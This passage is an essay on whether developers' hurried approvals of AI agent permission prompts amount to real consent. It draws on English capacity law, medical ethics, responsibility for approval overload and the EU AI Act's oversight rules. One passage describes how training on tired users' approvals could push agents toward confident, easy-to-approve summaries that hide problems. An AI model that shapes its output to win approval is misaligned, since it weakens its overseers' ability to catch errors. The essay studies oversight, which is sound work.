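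The argument should also be rejected because it implies that too many people lack capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any acceptable account of capacity must leave most ordinary adults with it most of the time. If sixty prompts were enough to remove it, many office workers would lack capacity by late afternoon, and other people would have a reason to decide for them.

Even so, a person with capacity can fail to give valid consent. The encyclopedia lists four usual requirements for consent in medicine: the person has capacity, the doctor discloses the relevant information, the person understands it, and the choice is voluntary. A person may therefore be able to understand the information without having understood it. A patient who signs a surgical consent form thinking it is a parking permit has capacity, but she has not agreed to an operation.

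The objection therefore refutes the claim that overload removed the developer's capacity, but it does not make her approval a good one. She could have understood the request but didn't, much as Miss T signed a refusal form she had not read.

### The English test and the adults it leaves out

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. A long queue of prompts resembles none of the examples in the official notes, which include psychiatric illness, dementia, brain damage and a toxic confusional state.

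Extreme exhaustion might count as a disturbance, since the Act covers temporary conditions. But it would have to make the developer unable to decide, not just worse at deciding. Anyone claiming she lacked capacity would have to prove it on the balance of probabilities, and an unwise decision would not be enough. The Act also forbids treating her as unable to decide until all practicable steps have been taken to help her. Ten quiet minutes would have been enough for her to decide, so she would pass the capacity test.

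English judges separately protect some adults who have capacity under the Act but can't choose freely. They do this through the High Court's "inherent jurisdiction", a common law power that they develop case by case. *Re SA* (2005) concerned a young woman who communicated in British Sign Language, which none of her family had learned. According to a commentary on the case, her family wanted to arrange a marriage for her in Pakistan. She was happy with an arranged marriage but wanted to be able to reject a particular husband. Mr Justice Munby held that the court could protect her, and that she must be properly informed about any specific marriage, in a way she could understand, before she entered into it.

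His judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, extends the power to vulnerable adults who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to give "a real and genuine consent". His examples of such reasons include deception, misinformation and fatigue. He added that the power is not strictly confined to vulnerable adults, although a court will more readily investigate when someone is vulnerable.

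The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012 that this protection had survived the Act. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) describes an elderly couple whose son allegedly bullied them, tried to make his father sign over the house and pressed them to move his mother into a care home. The court preferred to help such people regain control of their decisions rather than decide for them. Lord Justice Davis warned that adults are entitled to be irrational, and that intervention requires "much more" than an unwise choice.

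The barristers illustrate the gap in the Act with a restaurant where they can't read the Japanese menu and the staff speak no English. They can't choose a meal, though nothing is wrong with their brains. A judge should find them an interpreter, not order the food for them. A developer who has to approve a script she can't see is in much the same position, and a readable prompt would help her as an interpreter would help them.

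But the cases on vulnerable adults don't help the developer escape an approval she could have examined. SA couldn't communicate properly with her family, and the couple allegedly faced threats at home, whereas nobody prevented the developer from reading what she approved. The two cases are useful to her mainly because they treat having capacity and giving genuine consent as separate matters, and because they favour improving the conditions for deciding as the remedy.

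### A file rename and a deleted database

Suppose the fifty-ninth request was to rename a file and the sixtieth was to delete the company's customer database. The developer approved both in half a second without reading either.

Under the overload argument, both approvals would be invalid, while the Mental Capacity Act would treat both as decisions made with capacity. Neither answer is satisfying. Few people would mind an unread approval of a rename, which she could undo in seconds, but most would want more than a reflexive approval before the software destroyed the database.

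The sliding scale separates the developer's two approvals only if it measures how much of her ability she used, rather than how much she had. Lord Donaldson stated the idea in *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Renaming a file requires little capacity and deleting a database requires a lot. But the developer could have explained exactly what deleting the database would do, so she had enough capacity for either decision.

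That version gives sensible answers, but she can't easily follow it, because it is meant to tell her which requests to read and she has to read a request to learn how serious it is. Someone else has to sort the requests first. For example, the agent's maker could give deletions a different prompt, or have the software ignore a half-second approval of anything that can't be undone.

Some defenders of the sliding scale also think that a patient may have enough capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, because a mistaken refusal might kill her. With the database, a reflexive approval is the more dangerous mistake, because the company would lose its records, while a reflexive refusal would only delay the agent by a few minutes. The software could therefore act on a refusal from someone who hasn't read the request, but require more from the person before acting on an approval.

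### Criticisms of the sliding scale

Fogal and Schwan test the sliding scale with two imaginary patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each have an infected toe, moderate paranoia and the same ability to understand and reason. Both distrust their doctors and refuse amputation. Another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill Hansel because of his other illnesses, but Gretel's doctors could treat hers. It seems right to accept her refusal and override his, and the sliding scale allows this because under it she has capacity and he does not.

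Fogal and Schwan accept the verdicts but reject the reason given for them. They argue that how far a decision is a person's own depends on her mind and how she decided, and that greater danger doesn't in itself make it less her own. If capacity falls as the danger rises, it no longer measures autonomy, the ability to govern oneself. This approach also conceals paternalism (overruling people for their own good), because the doctors override Hansel to protect him but record that he couldn't decide. A finding of capacity also can't justify letting a patient decide, because the assessor has already weighed the patient's welfare in reaching it.

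The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that a patient who is competent to decide about a treatment should be free to make any decision about it, including a dangerous one. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock reply that assessing capacity has always meant balancing freedom against protection. If freedom were all that mattered, doctors would follow every choice a patient could express. Without the scale, a single standard would either be too low to protect Hansel or so high that it overruled Gretel about a far smaller risk.

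The same problem arises with prompts. If the developer had to examine every request closely, she would run out of time, but a glance would not be enough for the database request. Fogal and Schwan would treat autonomy as a matter of degree and weigh the stakes separately and openly. On their approach, the two clicks were equally thoughtless, but the software may still act on the rename because a mistake there does little harm.

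This seems the clearest account of the two clicks. It also makes the charge of paternalism easier to answer, because requiring more care from the developer before the database is deleted mainly protects the company and its customers.

### Approving a whole class of requests

An unread approval may also follow from an earlier, careful decision. The developer might decide on Monday that an agent can rename files in one project folder without asking. If she approves a rename in that folder on Thursday without reading the request, or never sees it, she has still decided about it in advance.

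In medical ethics, patients have a right to decline information as well as to receive it, so a patient can tell her surgeon that she would rather not hear the details. To do so knowingly, she must understand that she is giving something up. A patient who misses the details because she is distracted has not made that choice.

The Mental Capacity Act contains a more detailed model, the lasting power of attorney. In this document, one person (the donor) authorises another (the attorney) to make decisions for her, even after she loses capacity. The donor must have capacity when she signs it. She can attach restrictions, and she can revoke it at any time while she has capacity. The attorney cannot appoint a substitute, though the donor can name a replacement in the document. The attorney also cannot refuse life-sustaining treatment for the donor unless the document expressly allows it.

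These rules suggest what the developer should understand before she approves everything of a certain kind. She doesn't need to foresee each action, but she should know:

- what the permission covers, including whether other agents can use it;
- the worst result she could reasonably foresee;
- how to check what the agent has done and withdraw the permission.

She would meet these conditions if she allowed renames in a folder with a recent backup. She would not meet them if she allowed every Python command because she thought of Python as a tool for running tests, since that permission covers almost anything. By analogy with the rule on life-sustaining treatment, a general permission should not cover irreversible actions unless it explicitly includes them.

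The comparison with a power of attorney is imperfect. Someone who holds a power of attorney must act in the other person's best interests and can face legal consequences for abusing it. An agent has no such duty, so giving it wide permission is riskier.

A hurried click on "don't ask again" is not a careful decision, so giving permission in advance helps only if the developer is not rushed when doing so.

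She could also work out the odds and decide that reading a certain kind of prompt isn't worth her time. That would be a valid choice about her own files, but some people approve things to protect others. A Utah judge can't decide to trust the police and stop reading warrant applications, however rarely they contain mistakes, because the law requires a judge so that the police don't decide alone. A developer whose company relies on her to check deletions can't give up that check for the company either.

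### Responsibility for the number of requests

Whether an approval was a real decision is a separate question from who should pay for the damage. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel doesn't decide to leave the road, but she may be to blame for driving while exhausted. Similarly, the developer may be to blame for approving carelessly even if her approval didn't express a judgment. The case is harder when the party asking for approval also controls how often it asks.

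Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the makers of agents and the organisations that use them should bear much more of the burden. Users have to supervise the agent while getting their own work done. Companies tell them to double-check the agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. Relying on automation also weakens the skill and awareness that supervision requires, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare moments when it fails.

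They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is quick to skim, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to approve. Users would then find it even harder to notice problems.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want makers to request approval only for decisions that need a person's judgment, and to build in deliberate pauses, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want employers to provide breaks, keep staff practised in working without AI, and drop targets that reward speed over careful checking. They accept that users may dislike the pauses, and that measuring how well people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance.

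Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case about design than about long-term decline. Much of their evidence for decline comes from other uses of AI and from people's own accounts. One study measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, a very different task from approving commands. Anthropic's testers also approved most of the dangerous commands early in a session, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise.

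There is a good case for holding users responsible too. A developer who uses an agent chose it, benefits from its speed and decides how many agents to run. She alone may know that a folder holds the only backup. She can also copy the database, restrict the agent's access or stop it. If the agent's maker were always liable for bad approvals, she would have less reason to do any of this, and the maker would have a reason to block useful work.

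If every approval moved all the blame to the person who clicked, the system's maker could reduce its own risk by asking more often, which would leave that person less time for each request. A hospital faces a similar temptation to add an alert so that any later mistake can be blamed on the clinician who dismissed it.

An approval should therefore shift responsibility only as far as the person had a fair chance to judge the request. Suppose a developer has 30 minutes a day to review requests, and one agent on its normal settings sends 40, which she can judge in that time. If she starts four more agents, she has caused the overload and should answer for much of it. If a single agent sends 200 requests, most of them trivial, the agent's maker has caused the overload. The maker should also answer for a prompt that hides what a command does, even if it is the only prompt of the day.

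What the maker knows also matters. Anthropic found that testers approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. It has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of all prompts and, more recently, 97 per cent. If testers and users behaved alike, and 10 in every 10,000 commands were dangerous, about 9 in every 10,000 approved commands would be dangerous at either approval rate, so a click would be almost no evidence that a command was safe. This is only a rough illustration, because testers and users are different groups, but a company with such data can't reasonably treat a click as proof that somebody checked the command.

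### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act does divide the responsibility, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

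These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

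Many approval requests will also fall outside these duties. For the listed uses, a system's classification depends on its purpose and how people use it, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A system that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, while a developer's file-tidying agent normally would not. The Act calls an organisation or person that uses a system a deployer, but someone who uses an agent only for private purposes has no deployer duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

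Neither article limits how many decisions an overseer may receive or sets a minimum time for each. A regulator could read "necessary support" to include enough time, and an employer who gave one person 200 decisions and 30 minutes would struggle to show that she could monitor the system properly. But the requirement to stay aware of automation bias is weak protection against habituation, because people can overlook familiar prompts even when they know they tend to.
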